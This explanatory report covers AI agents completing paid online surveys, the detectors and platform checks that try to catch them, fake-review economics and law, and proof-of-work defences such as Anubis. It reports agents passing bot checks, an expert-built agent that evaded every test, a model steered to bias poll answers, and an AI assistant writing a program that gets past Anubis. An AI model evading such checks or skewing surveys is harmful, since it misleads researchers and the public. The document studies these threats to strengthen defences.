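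| Agent | Cost per survey | Typical time | Left from $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three open models on the researchers' own computer | Electricity only | 5–10 minutes | about $0.98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $0.04 | 2.4 minutes | $0.96 |
| Browser Use | $0.05 | 1.2 minutes | $0.95 |
| Perplexity Comet | $0.50 | 6.9 minutes | $0.50 |
| GPT Agent | $0.50 | 8.1 minutes | $0.50 |
| GPT-4o | $0.60 | 2.7 minutes | $0.40 |
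| Manus 1.6 Lite | $1.81 | 7.6 minutes | −$0.81 |

The figure for the open models assumes 2 cents of electricity per survey, roughly what a powerful home computer uses in ten minutes, and excludes the price of the computer. A computer that takes ten minutes per survey could earn at most about $6 an hour, and only if another survey were always available.

Each of the nine agents failed at least one check, but none failed them all. reCAPTCHA v3 flagged two agents on every run and never flagged three others. Cloudflare's check caught none. The open models, the cheapest to run, passed most checks but reliably obeyed one instruction that the researchers had hidden from human readers. A researcher who relied on a single check would therefore miss some agents entirely.

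Written answers distinguished agents from people best. Rilla and colleagues measured how far each of nine agents was from the average human, and all nine were much further away in their written answers than in their timing or scale ratings. The open models were the furthest away.

This may be less useful for catching individual cheats than it sounds. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, had agents imitate particular people who had filled in real surveys before AI models were common. Existing detectors did little better than chance. The researchers' own method, which compares a respondent's answers across the whole survey, caught 27.7% of the agents at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of people, compared with 12% for the best existing detectors.

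The two results are compatible. Rilla and colleagues compared groups of answers, and a difference between groups can be clear even when many individuals overlap. Their agents also had only a basic persona to follow. The second study is the better guide for a researcher deciding whether to reject one respondent. In a survey of 1,000 respondents that included 20 agents, the new method would catch five or six of the agents and wrongly flag 49 people.

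### Three kinds of AI use

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) accept that AI can cause problems for surveys but argue that Westwood and others conflate three situations: a person asking a chatbot for help with an answer, a person giving an agent a link to complete one survey, and an agent repeatedly taking surveys in a managed panel under one identity with no human involved. They write that Westwood demonstrated the second, but that the claim of an "existential threat" depends on the third.

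Companies that sell access to managed panels of survey takers, such as Prolific and CloudResearch, record each member's behavior and device and can look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. Passing as human in one survey therefore doesn't show that an AI agent could avoid detection for months.

The distinction is sound, though of the five people who made it, one works at Prolific and another used to advise the company. PNAS, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026. The reply's complaint that Westwood withheld code is overstated, because Westwood released the code for generating and analyzing the answers and held back only the scripts that submit them.

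Westwood and Frederick presented further evidence in a 2026 reply in the same journal, *Empirical evidence that AI survey contamination is real and substantial*. They audited one platform, using typing speed and pasting to identify AI answers. Rothschild and colleagues object that these signs point to people getting help from a chatbot, that the reported rate is probably higher than researchers would see after routine quality controls, and that the audit did not report its questionnaire or sampling method. The first objection matters most, because a person who pastes in a chatbot's paragraph may still have chosen their other answers honestly.

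Help from chatbots is common on some platforms. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin found signs of it in under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They could not confirm which answers a model had written, and they saw no agents. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026), by some of the nine-agent test's researchers, reports that 45% of Prolific participants in a pilot study tried to copy or paste on a page with a written question. Some may have been looking up a word or moving their own text, so the 45% figure is an upper limit on AI use.

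Odd response times are even weaker evidence of bots. Van der Stigchel and colleagues had suggested from such times that bots might already be on Prolific. After Chetverikov replied in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now* (2026), they conceded in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) that the response times couldn't establish that bots were there.

### How many agents are there?

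Two larger studies tried to measure what share of survey responses come from AI agents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) covered 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It detected agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and in no more than 1% on any other platform. Even the flagged MTurk responses looked more like the work of older scripts than of AI models, because they showed poor comprehension, whereas AI models that took the same survey did better than people.

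Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a trial in which a detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Prolific paid for the trial and supplied the detector. Westwood, who had declined to take part, objected that outsiders can't test the detector. The trial also used only five kinds of agent, so a better-disguised one might still get through.

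*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is a university study published in October, with public methods and data. The researchers gave 12 tests for detecting AI to 211 people in person. Some tests were useless because more than 16% of these people failed them. The researchers kept the five that best separated people from commercial agents, then counted the survey respondents who failed at least one. The last column below is adjusted for the 2.4% of people who failed in person, on the assumption that the tests catch every agent.

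| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | After allowing for false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | 0% |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 3.7% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6.4% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 8.6% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% | 39.5% |

These rates are well above those Gordon and colleagues found, probably because the tests also catch people who paste text or look up answers. People who took the survey in person had less chance to do either, because research assistants supervised them. The true share of agents on most platforms is therefore likely to be lower than the figure in the last column. Gordon and colleagues also limited their sample to people with high approval ratings, who may cheat less. Both studies found the highest rates on MTurk,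 which stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026. Zhang and colleagues ranked Prolific best without using Prolific's detector.

Suspicious responses changed the results. Zhang and colleagues asked all participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among the people tested in person. Removing the flagged responses lowered the MTurk average to 1.22, and the remaining difference from the in-person average could have been due to chance.

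A survey that doesn't recruit from a panel can fare much worse. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers promoted through clinics, professional groups and social media in September 2025. They expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and the researchers suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

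### Why don't more agents take surveys?

If an agent can earn $1.50 for 5 cents, we would expect far more of them. But the 5 cents leaves out the account. Suppose a platform catches an agent with probability d on each survey, then closes the account and refuses to pay for that survey. An account completes (1 − d)/d paid surveys on average before it closes, so with pay w and running cost r its expected profit, before the cost of the account, is

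(w × (1 − d) − r) / d.

This is the most that an operator can afford to pay for an account. The table uses Westwood's figures of $1.50 and 5 cents.

| Chance of being caught on each survey | Paid surveys per account | Most an account is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | $143.50 |
| 5% | 19 | $27.50 |
| 27.7% | 2.6 | $3.73 |
| 50% | 1 | $1.40 |

If a fraudster needs only a 26-cent phone code to open an account, fraud is profitable even when the platform catches half of all attempts. If opening an account also requires a stolen identity document and a matching face, a fairly weak detector may make fraud unprofitable. CloudResearch says its Connect panel requires a government ID and a matching selfie. It acknowledges that fraudsters could use stolen identities but calls this "much harder to scale".

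A platform can't close every account that a weak detector flags, though. If the detector wrongly flags 5% of honest responses at random, it will flag 64% of honest members at least once over 20 surveys. The platform would have to wait for repeated flags, which gives agents more time to earn.

Platforms can also limit how much an account earns. Verasight says it restricts the number of surveys each member may take. An agent's main advantage over a dishonest person is that it saves labor, but it saves little if an account can take only five surveys a week, which a person can easily do by hand. Fraudsters are short of accounts and invitations, and an AI model doesn't provide them. This may explain much of the gap between what agents can do and how often researchers find them.

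Existing agents also involve a trade-off between price and avoiding detection. Zhang and colleagues asked independent experts to build agents that would pass as human. The researchers' tests detected all six agents whose designers hadn't seen the survey. A seventh designer, who knew every test in advance and could practice on them, built an agent that was never detected, though it didn't attempt reCAPTCHA v3. That agent cost $6.23 and took 22.5 minutes per survey, for which it would have earned $1.

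This trade-off may not last. Rilla and colleagues warn that free models remove the cost that has limited the use of agents, and that today's low numbers are a poor guide to future risk. Their cheap agents failed some checks, but they were small models that nobody had trained to imitate people. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

### What the remedies cost

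Some remedies cost almost nothing. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone used it. On MTurk, they blocked copying and pasting, which reduced AI use but made the answers worse.

The table estimates the cost of 1,000 usable responses at $1.50 each. The shares for trap questions, prescreening and voter records come from the methodology of the Pew Research Center report, which screened 11,114 opt-in respondents from November 2024 in three ways. Of these, 9,151 passed trap questions, 5,745 passed an automated prescreening system, and 3,977 were matched to voter records. The other costs are assumptions.

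| Remedy | Cost of 1,000 usable responses | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | Payment only |
| Identity check | $1,540 | $2 per member, spread over 50 surveys |
| Free-text analysis | $1,580 | Replacing the 5% of people wrongly flagged |
| Trap questions | $1,820 | 82% pass |
| Automated prescreening | $2,900 | 52% pass |
| Matching to voter records | $4,190 | 36% match |
| Recruitment by post | $30,000 | $2 per letter, one in ten replies, $10 reward |
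| Face-to-face interviews | $100,000 | Four hours of work each at $25 an hour |

A researcher who doesn't have to pay for rejected respondents would spend less than the amounts in the table. Pew's sample also came from a marketplace that combines many sources, and better panels should have fewer respondents rejected. Gordon and colleagues found that panels which recruit their own members cost more per response but were the cheapest overall after researchers removed the bad data.

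The cheaper remedies leave large gaps. Trap questions wouldn't have stopped Westwood's model, and checking respondents against voter records excludes honest people who haven't registered. In a Pew report, Mercer (2026) concluded that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method reliably solves the problem.

A verified member can still let an agent answer, so an identity check is worse value than it looks in the table. The check may also discourage people from taking surveys about drug use or illness, since they have to show who they are first. A personhood credential, a digital proof of being one real person that doesn't reveal which one, might reduce that reluctance.

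Panizza, Kyrychenko and Roozenbeek (2026), in *Survey-taking AI tools surpass human abilities*, propose asking harder questions and looking for answers that exceed the limits of human reasoning. This at least doesn't require people to outperform a machine. But Westwood warns that elaborate tests can filter out people with less education or those answering in a second language, and losing them biases a poll even if every remaining respondent is human.

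On these assumptions, recruiting by post costs about 20 times as much as an unscreened opt-in sample, but a pollster can spread the cost by inviting the same people to later surveys. Recruiting by post also keeps out people and programs that join only for the money, because they can't choose to receive a letter. Someone who receives one could still ask a chatbot for help.

A well-run opt-in panel is probably good enough for a student testing which of two slogans is easier to remember. A health agency that wants to know whether 1% or 3% of people have a rare habit should pay for a random sample, because a few percent of bogus answers could triple the result.

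### Manipulators can afford to lose money

Someone who wants to change a poll's result doesn't need to profit from the survey payments. The undetected agent cost $6.23 per completed survey, $5.23 more than it earned, so a fraudster seeking the payments would have no reason to use it. But 52 answers would cost only $324, which a campaign or a foreign government could easily afford, even if it had to spend many times as much on accounts.

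Westwood's model was easy to steer. Asked to name America's main military rival, it answered China 86% of the time, but a one-sentence instruction never to reflect badly on China lowered this to 12%. Told to favor the Republicans, it chose their candidate for 2028 in 97% of trials, up from 38%. The mix of party loyalties its personas reported stayed about the same, so a pollster who compared that mix with earlier polls would not have noticed the manipulation.

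A low rate of AI agents among respondents is less reassuring about manipulation than about fraud for pay. If 1% of the respondents in a 1,599-person poll were agents, there would be 16 of them. Agents used only to collect survey payments would split their votes and barely affect the result. But if all 16 backed the trailing candidate, they could have changed who led in the closest of the 2024 polls. Field studies of general-purpose surveys also wouldn't detect an attacker who waited for one particular poll.

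Random selection protects surveys better than a higher price for impersonation would. To expect 52 of the 1,599 responses to a postal survey of randomly selected households, an attacker would have to control about 3% of the households that reply, spread across the country.

Another, easier way to publish a false poll is to make up the results, which checks on respondents can't prevent. In *Synthetic everything is warping America*, the Axios reporter Neal Rothschild (2026) described how a polling firm confessed in August 2026 to faking poll results for two prominent races and called the operation a "short-term social experiment".

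## Can reviews and ratings survive cheap fake reviewers?

A product's star rating, like an opinion poll, is an average of answers from strangers. But a rating also affects what the seller earns, because shoppers use it to decide what to buy.

### Why a good record keeps sellers honest

A shopper who pays a stranger in advance risks never getting the goods. Reputation reduces this risk by making cheating expensive. Suppose a seller can gain $50 by keeping a buyer's money and sending nothing. If a good record is worth an extra $2 on each sale and one bad comment would destroy it, cheating pays only for a seller who expects to make fewer than 25 more sales.

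Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite two early studies of eBay which suggest that negative comments lowered selling prices for at least some products, while positive comments had no clear effect. Some sellers went to great lengths to avoid negative comments. After one order went wrong, the seller sent the buyer a check for more than the purchase price and asked him not to post one.

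The threat of a bad review works only if the record stays with the seller. On many websites, a seller with a bad record can register again under a new name.

### What free names cost newcomers

In Friedman and Resnick's model, members of a large group meet in random pairs each round, and each chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, a fraction α of the members leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can see the full history of every name.

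If names are permanent, members can cooperate with everyone except those who cheated in the previous round. A cheater gains 1 point immediately but can expect to lose more than that in the next round, so everyone cooperates.

If new names are free, the cheat can take the extra point, drop the name and return as a newcomer whom everyone trusts. The group could respond by never cooperating again after one act of cheating. That would deter cheats in theory, but a single troublemaker or accidental move would end cooperation for everybody.

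A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established members sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it, so that starting again under a new name costs as much as cheating gains. In a very large group whose members rarely make mistakes, the necessary chance of being cheated is

1 / ((1 − α)(2 − α)).

If a tenth of the members leave each round (α = 0.1), established members must cheat the newcomers they meet 58% of the time. An honest newcomer then expects about 1.05 points less from the first round than under full trust. Those who stay recover only part of this loss by cheating later newcomers, because each time the established member gains 1 point and the newcomer loses 2. The group loses α/(2 − α), or about 5%, of the points that full trust would produce. Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does noticeably better if the group is large, names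 are free and people sometimes make mistakes.

Real newcomers face worse terms than established users. An eBay seller may wait for a new buyer's check to clear before sending the goods, and new sellers may have to accept lower prices. When strangers trade Magic: The Gathering cards online, the one without a record has to send their card first. Charging for usernames or limiting each person to one could reduce the need to treat newcomers this way.

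Fake reviews undermine the model's assumption that everyone's record is accurate. A seller with a new name and fifty bought reviews looks established and can skip the dues that an honest newcomer still faces.

### Buying five-star reviews on Amazon

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022), in *The Market for Fake Reviews*, observed sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 such groups on an average day, each with around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. By June 2020, research assistants had identified about 1,500 products whose sellers sought reviews this way. The researchers tracked the reviews, prices and sales ranks of these products on Amazon, as well as the reviews of 2,714 competing products.

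Typically, the reviewer bought the product and posted a five-star review, and the seller refunded the price through PayPal. About 15% of products also came with a commission, which averaged $6.24. The average product cost $33, so the refund made up about 97% of what a seller paid a reviewer. AI can write the review but doesn't reduce the refund. Amazon labelled the review a "Verified Purchase" because the reviewer had bought the product.

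After sellers began recruiting paid reviewers, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the weekly number of reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20, though some of the extra sales were the paid reviewers' own purchases. Sellers also cut prices and advertised more during these campaigns, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the reviews. To separate it out, He and colleagues used a temporary change in Amazon's policy on deleting reviews, and they still found a large effect on sales.

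The share of one-star reviews rose by about 70% after sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days, more than a fifth of ratings were one-star two months later. These ratings suggest that sellers weren't simply using fake reviews like advertising, to get good products noticed, which some economists had argued could be fairly harmless. Later customers would then have been satisfied. Some of them may have given one star to correct an inflated rating rather than because the product was terrible, but they had still received less than the reviews led them to expect.

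Amazon eventually deleted 43% of these products' reviews, compared with 23% for products that He and colleagues had not seen recruiting reviewers. But the median deleted review stayed up for 53 days, while half of the recruiting campaigns lasted six days or less. The products also kept their improved positions in Amazon's search results for at least two months after recruiting ended.

### From 4.0 to 4.5 stars

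If a product has n reviews with an average of r, the number of five-star reviews needed to raise the average to t is

n × (t − r) / (5 − t).

Raising a product's average rating from 4.0 to 4.5 stars takes as many fake five-star reviews as the product already has reviews. The median product in He and colleagues' sample had 45 reviews. If a site rounds to the nearest half star, an average of 4.25 appears as 4.5, so a product with 45 reviews needs only 15 fake ones.

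The table shows the estimated cost of each review to the seller of a $33 product, assuming that the product costs $10 to make and ship and that the marketplace keeps 15% of the price. The seller receives the other 85% from the sale, then refunds the full $33. The account costs 18 cents, based on the earlier prices for a puzzle answer, an email address, a network address and an Amazon verification code.

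| Cost to the seller | No purchase required | Purchase required |
|---|---|---|
| Account | $0.18 | The recruited buyer has one |
| Text | Less than $0.01 | The buyer writes it |
| Making and shipping the product | none | $10.00 |
| Marketplace's fee | none | $4.95 |
| Average commission | none | $0.94 |
| One review | $0.18 | $15.89 |
| 45 reviews | $8 | $715 |

The seller earns $18.05 from each genuine sale of this product. One extra sale therefore covers the cost of 45 fake reviews if the site doesn't require reviewers to buy the product, but if it does, covering the cost takes 40 extra sales. That would take ten weeks at four extra sales a week, the increase that He and colleagues observed. With purchases required, 15 reviews would take 14 extra sales, or less than a month.

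AI lowers the cost of a fake review much more where no purchase is required. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026) lists OpenAI's prices for 2023 and 2024 and gives an average length of 33 words for reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses. At those prices, generating the text of a thousand such reviews cost about $1.32 with GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and less than 3 cents with GPT-4o mini eight months later. A person who earned $5 an hour and needed a minute per review would cost $83 for the same thousand. Replacing that person with AI cuts the total cost of a fake review by about a third if no purchase is required, but by only half of 1% if one is.

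It takes far fewer reviews to damage a rival. To lower an average from r to t with one-star reviews, an attacker needs

n × (r − t) / (t − 1).

Lowering a product's average rating from 4.5 to 4.0 takes only one fake one-star review for every six existing reviews, or eight for a product that has 45. These would cost about $1.42 if the site doesn't require purchases. If it does, the attacker has to pay the rival $33 per review, or $264 for all eight, and can get that money back only by returning the goods.

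### Are AI-written reviews already common?

Trustpilot lets people review a business without proof of a purchase, but marks a review as verified if it can link the review to a confirmed experience. Lerman and colleagues looked for signs of AI in 13.8 million reviews by comparing verified and unverified ones in the week before and the week after each of ten dates when OpenAI released a model or cut prices.

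After these dates, the average unverified rating fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones, and the share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points. Most of the effect came from new models. Price cuts may have mattered little because the text was already so cheap that a further discount hardly changed the cost of a fake review.

Lerman and colleagues suggest that businesses were using AI to attack their rivals, but the researchers couldn't tell who posted the reviews or which ones AI had written. Real customers might also have used a new chatbot to write complaints they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. The reviews' length and similarity to one another didn't change significantly. One of the ten dates is that of a discount on a model for live conversation, which would be an odd choice for writing reviews.

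The study also doesn't show how common AI-written reviews are, because it measures only short-term changes in the reviews that Trustpilot left up. Trustpilot removes about 6% of reviews as fake, and it may be better at catching fake reviews that businesses write to praise themselves than ones written to hurt another business.

Readers are poor at recognizing AI-written reviews. Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 British adults 25 Amazon reviews and 25 written by OpenAI's o1 model. The participants classified 50.8% correctly, about as well as guessing. They recognized 36% of the AI reviews and mistook 34% of the human ones for AI. They were more suspicious of praise, so fake negative reviews were more likely to fool them.

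Seven AI models did no better, with accuracy between 36% and 50%. One, Grok-3, classified every review as real. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better at both writing fake reviews and detecting them.

Even a perfect AI detector would not reliably identify fake reviews, because an honest customer may ask a chatbot to tidy up a review, and the Amazon reviewers recruited on Facebook were real people. Websites can also use evidence other than the text. Trustpilot says that its software, which looks for signs like unusual or coordinated activity, finds about 82% of the fake reviews the company removes.

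### The law against fake reviews

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, announced a rule against fake reviews in August 2024. According to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026), it took effect on October 21, 2024, and covers AI-generated reviews. The rule bans writing, buying or selling reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's existence or experience. It also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative, which would cover the refunds that He and colleagues observed. The rule also covers undisclosed reviews by insiders, threats against critics, and fake followers. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

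The FTC took its first public enforcement action under the rule in December 2025, when it sent warning letters to ten unnamed companies, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*. DLA Piper's *FTC issues consumer review warning letters and vacates AI consent order* (2025) reported that the FTC announced the same day that it had withdrawn an earlier order against an AI company over fake reviews.

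In April 2026 the FTC accused TruHeight, which sells supplements meant to make children taller, of publishing several thousand five-star reviews written by its own employees. The FTC also alleged that TruHeight had offered free and discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews and used bots to comment on its social media pages. TruHeight and its two principals agreed to pay $750,000 under an order that the FTC later finalized.

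A case against Premium Home Service followed in May. The FTC says the company created thousands of fake listings for local repair businesses and invented five-star reviews to dilute real one-star ones. The complaint alleges that employees and their relatives posted some of the reviews and that the company bought others, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule*. In October a court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics, which the FTC accuses of deceptive review practices, among other things (*FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026)).

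These penalties would deter sellers only if enough of them expected to be caught. If a fake review earns $10, the maximum fine makes it unprofitable when the chance of paying that fine exceeds about 1 in 5,300. But actual fines may be far lower. If TruHeight posted 3,000 fake reviews, it paid at most $250 for each, since some of the money may have been for its alleged false health claims. A $250 fine would make a $10 review unprofitable only if the chance of paying it exceeded 4%, which seems unlikely with so few public cases.

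British and European law also puts duties on the businesses that display reviews. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans fake reviews and requires those who publish reviews to take reasonable steps to keep fakes out. Since April 2025, the competition regulator has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. European Union rules that have applied since May 2022 also ban fake reviews, and require traders to say whether and how they check that reviewers have used or bought the product. One advantage of making publishers responsible is that a marketplace can see payments and account histories that a regulator would have to demand. A 2023 British government study, cited by Meng and colleagues, estimated that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was probably fake.

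### Real purchases, old accounts and trusted friends

The three main defences check different things, and each has a cost for honest people.

| Defence | What has to be real | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase | The transaction | People who received the product as a gift or bought it elsewhere |
| Weighting by account history | The account's past activity | New reviewers |
| Ratings from people the reader trusts | A person the reader knows | Readers whose friends haven't tried the product |

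A verified-purchase check doesn't require the reviewer to be human. If an AI agent buys a kettle for its owner and later posts the owner's opinion, the review is useful to other shoppers. The reviews by people recruited on Facebook were worthless, even though those people would have passed any test for humans.

Meng and colleagues conclude that review sites need trustworthy purchase verification, and the cost estimates support this conclusion. However, requiring a purchase makes fake reviews more expensive but doesn't ensure that reviews are honest. A seller can buy its own product through accounts it controls and recover both the money and the goods, losing little more than the marketplace's fee and the postage.

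A site that accepted only verified reviews would also lose some genuine complaints. Before the dates that Lerman and colleagues studied, unverified ratings on Trustpilot were already about one star lower than verified ratings for the same company. Fake reviews may explain part of this gap, but it may also exist because angry customers prefer to stay anonymous and businesses mainly invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

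Weighting reviews by account history puts newcomers at a disadvantage, like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model. If a new account counts for a tenth of an established one, raising the 45-review product to 4.5 stars takes 450 new accounts, which cost about $80 instead of $8. An honest newcomer's review also loses nine-tenths of its influence. AI can cheaply give an account a history of comments, but not of purchases. Sellers can also get around the weighting by recruiting people with established accounts, as sellers on Facebook did.

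Any of these checks would work better if the site punished sellers sooner. One suggestion, from He and colleagues, is to lower a product's position in search results when the site deletes its fake reviews. This could make buying fake reviews unprofitable, because the seller would lose sales along with the reviews. A marketplace that earns a fee on every sale would lose some income in the short term.

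Ratings from people the reader already trusts are the hardest to fake in bulk, because the reader can ignore strangers' accounts no matter how many there are. But the people a reader trusts often haven't used the product. If one household in 200 has bought a particular kettle, a reader with 50 trusted friends in different households has a 22% chance of knowing someone who owns it. Including friends of friends would raise that chance, but a single careless friend could then let fake reviewers in. The method works better for restaurants in the reader's own town, because several friends have probably eaten at the same places.

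## Can fees, deposits or computation replace the tests?

In the earlier example, a shop raised the price of a fake review from 18 cents to almost $16 by accepting reviews only from buyers, and it never had to check whether the reviewer was human. Other websites could similarly require strangers to pay a fee, leave a refundable deposit or have their computers perform a calculation.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence used education to show when a requirement like this can separate two groups that look alike. Suppose an able worker produces 2 units, a less able one produces 1, and employers can't tell them apart. A course of length y takes effort equivalent to y units of pay for a less able student, but only y/2 for an able one. If employers pay 2 to everyone who finishes the course and 1 to everyone else, finishing raises pay by 1. Less able students stay away if y is more than 1, and able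 students enrol if y is less than 2. Any length between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups, even if the course teaches nothing.

Finishing the course is a costly signal, an action that shows something about the sender because it would cost a pretender more than the pretender would gain. For a website, let G be what an impersonator gains from an account and H what an honest user gains. A signal works if it costs the impersonator more than G and the honest user less than H.

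In Spence's example, able students pay less than others for the same course. A flat fee F costs everyone the same, so it works only if

G < F < H.

An account must therefore be worth more to an honest user than to an impersonator. Paying F shows that the account is worth at least F to the payer, but not that the payer is human or has paid only once.

### Ten seconds of computing per email

In 1992, Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed reducing junk email by requiring anyone who writes to a stranger to attach proof that their computer had done some work for that particular message. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, give the example of a proof that takes ten seconds to compute. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would hardly notice, but a spammer's computer could send only 8,640 a day.

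Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently, makes the sender's computer search for a number. The computer combines each number it tries with the recipient's address and the time, then runs them through a function whose output nobody can predict. It stops when the output starts with enough zeros. The search takes many attempts, but the recipient can check the answer with one calculation.

Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. A spammer's computer cost at most $1 a day to own, power and connect, and the spammer might want another $1 in profit. Advertisers paid around 0.005 cents per email, so each computer had to send 40,000 emails a day to earn that $2. A puzzle that took just over two seconds per email would keep it from sending that many.

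But spammers could raise their prices to make up for the lost volume. Only about 0.003% of spam led to a sale, so at 0.1 cents per email, a price spammers had charged in the past, an advertiser would pay $33 for each sale. Companies that made fake medicines for $2.50 and sold them for $59.95 could afford this. The spammer would then need to send only 2,000 emails a day, and preventing that would require a puzzle that takes 43 seconds to solve for each email.

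Spammers would buy fast computers, and even puzzles designed to reduce that advantage ran four times as quickly on the fastest machines as on the slowest. A puzzle that limited the fastest computers to 2,000 emails a day would therefore limit the slowest to about 500. That is only about eight times the 60 or so legitimate emails that the average computer sent each day, not counting mailing lists.

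Spammers could also use other people's computers. If they controlled a million infected machines, keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean requiring nearly six minutes of computing per message. This would limit each machine to 250 messages a day, only four times the average.

Laurie and Clayton compared these limits with the records of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. On one ordinary weekday, 0.6% of customers sent more than eight times the average and 1.6% sent more than four times. But many people switched on their computers shortly before sending email, so they couldn't spread the computation over the whole day. When Laurie and Clayton measured email by the hour, they found that the puzzles would have inconvenienced 5–13% of customers.

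Dwork agreed that hijacked computers made the scheme unusable for email, according to CircleID. In a 2004 reply to Clayton, Adam Back said he was using Hashcash to help honest messages get past spam filters, without requiring it of everyone. Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a filter had already flagged as suspicious. Both ideas spare most honest senders the computation, but they still rely mainly on the filter to identify spam.

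### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Proof of work returned in 2025 as a defence against scrapers, programs that copy websites, often to collect material for AI models. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask scrapers to keep out, but *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that they don't always comply. Blocking their network addresses has also become difficult. UNC Libraries' *Library IT vs. the AI bots* describes a flood of searches that came from ordinary American internet providers and looked like individual readers using the catalogue.

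Anubis, a free program, makes a visitor's browser solve a puzzle like Hashcash's before it can open a page. Duke University Libraries began using it in June 2025, after automated visits had raised traffic on its catalogue from about one request a second to over 40 and made the catalogue stop working. The library's websites then responded much faster. In a forum thread about *Traffic management and bot protection for the OAPEN Library and DOAB*, an operator of the journal site Journal.fi reported that Anubis had cut traffic by 60–70% with no reports of blocked visitors. Some blocked visitors may have left without complaining. The drop also caused trouble for journals that have to report visitor numbers to funders.

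These are impressive results for a puzzle that costs a scraper almost nothing. Ormandy calculated in *Anubis* (2025) that in about six minutes, a free cloud server could solve one puzzle for each of the estimated 11,508 sites that used the program, which would give it a week's access to all of them. A website operator called Symbiote reported receiving over a million requests from more than 500,000 addresses, and another commenter pointed out that such a scraper would need 500,000 solutions. At Ormandy's speed, those would take 4.3 hours and cost about 4 cents, if an hour of computing costs 1 cent. Symbiote suspected that the addresses belonged to hacked computers, in which case the computers' owners would pay for the computing.

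Honest visitors take longer than scrapers to get through the same puzzle. Zakaria (2026), in *Who does Anubis actually stop?*, estimates that a specialised program solves it in 1.3 milliseconds and a browser in 130, and that a person waits one to five seconds once page loading is included. Phones and old computers take longer. Some text browsers and screen readers don't run JavaScript, the browser code that Anubis relies on, so their users can't get in at all. This reverses Spence's example, in which the signal was easier to produce for the people it should let through.

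Duke attributes the improvement to bots tending not to run JavaScript. If so, Anubis kept scrapers out mainly because their makers hadn't yet added the necessary software, rather than because of the cost of the computing. Such protection can disappear quickly. In August 2025, bots that had learned to pass Anubis were slowing down the code-hosting site Codeberg, according to *Codeberg beset by AI bots that now bypass Anubis defense*, Briefly's summary of a report in The Register. Three months later, Brucker (2025), in *More attacks by dump AI-bots*, still found that Anubis greatly reduced server load, but expected crawlers to adapt as more sites adopted it. By July 2026, an AI assistant had written Zakaria a program that got through Anubis.

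### A dollar to post

On October 17, 2023, X, formerly Twitter, began testing a $1 annual fee for new users in New Zealand and the Philippines. They had to verify a phone number and then pay the fee before they could post, reply or like, according to X's *Not A Bot* (2023). Those who didn't pay could still read posts, watch videos and follow accounts. X said the fee was meant to reduce spam and bots and was "not a profit driver" (Fortune, 2023).

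A $1 fee is large compared with the other costs of a fake account. At the earlier prices, with verification codes for X averaging 10 cents, opening a thousand accounts costs about $158. The fee raises this to $1,158. If each account also posts AI-written text for a month, and half of the accounts survive, the amount an operator must earn from each survivor to break even rises from 63 cents to $2.63. The fee would make the accounts unprofitable for an operator who earns $1 from each survivor, but not for one who earns $5.

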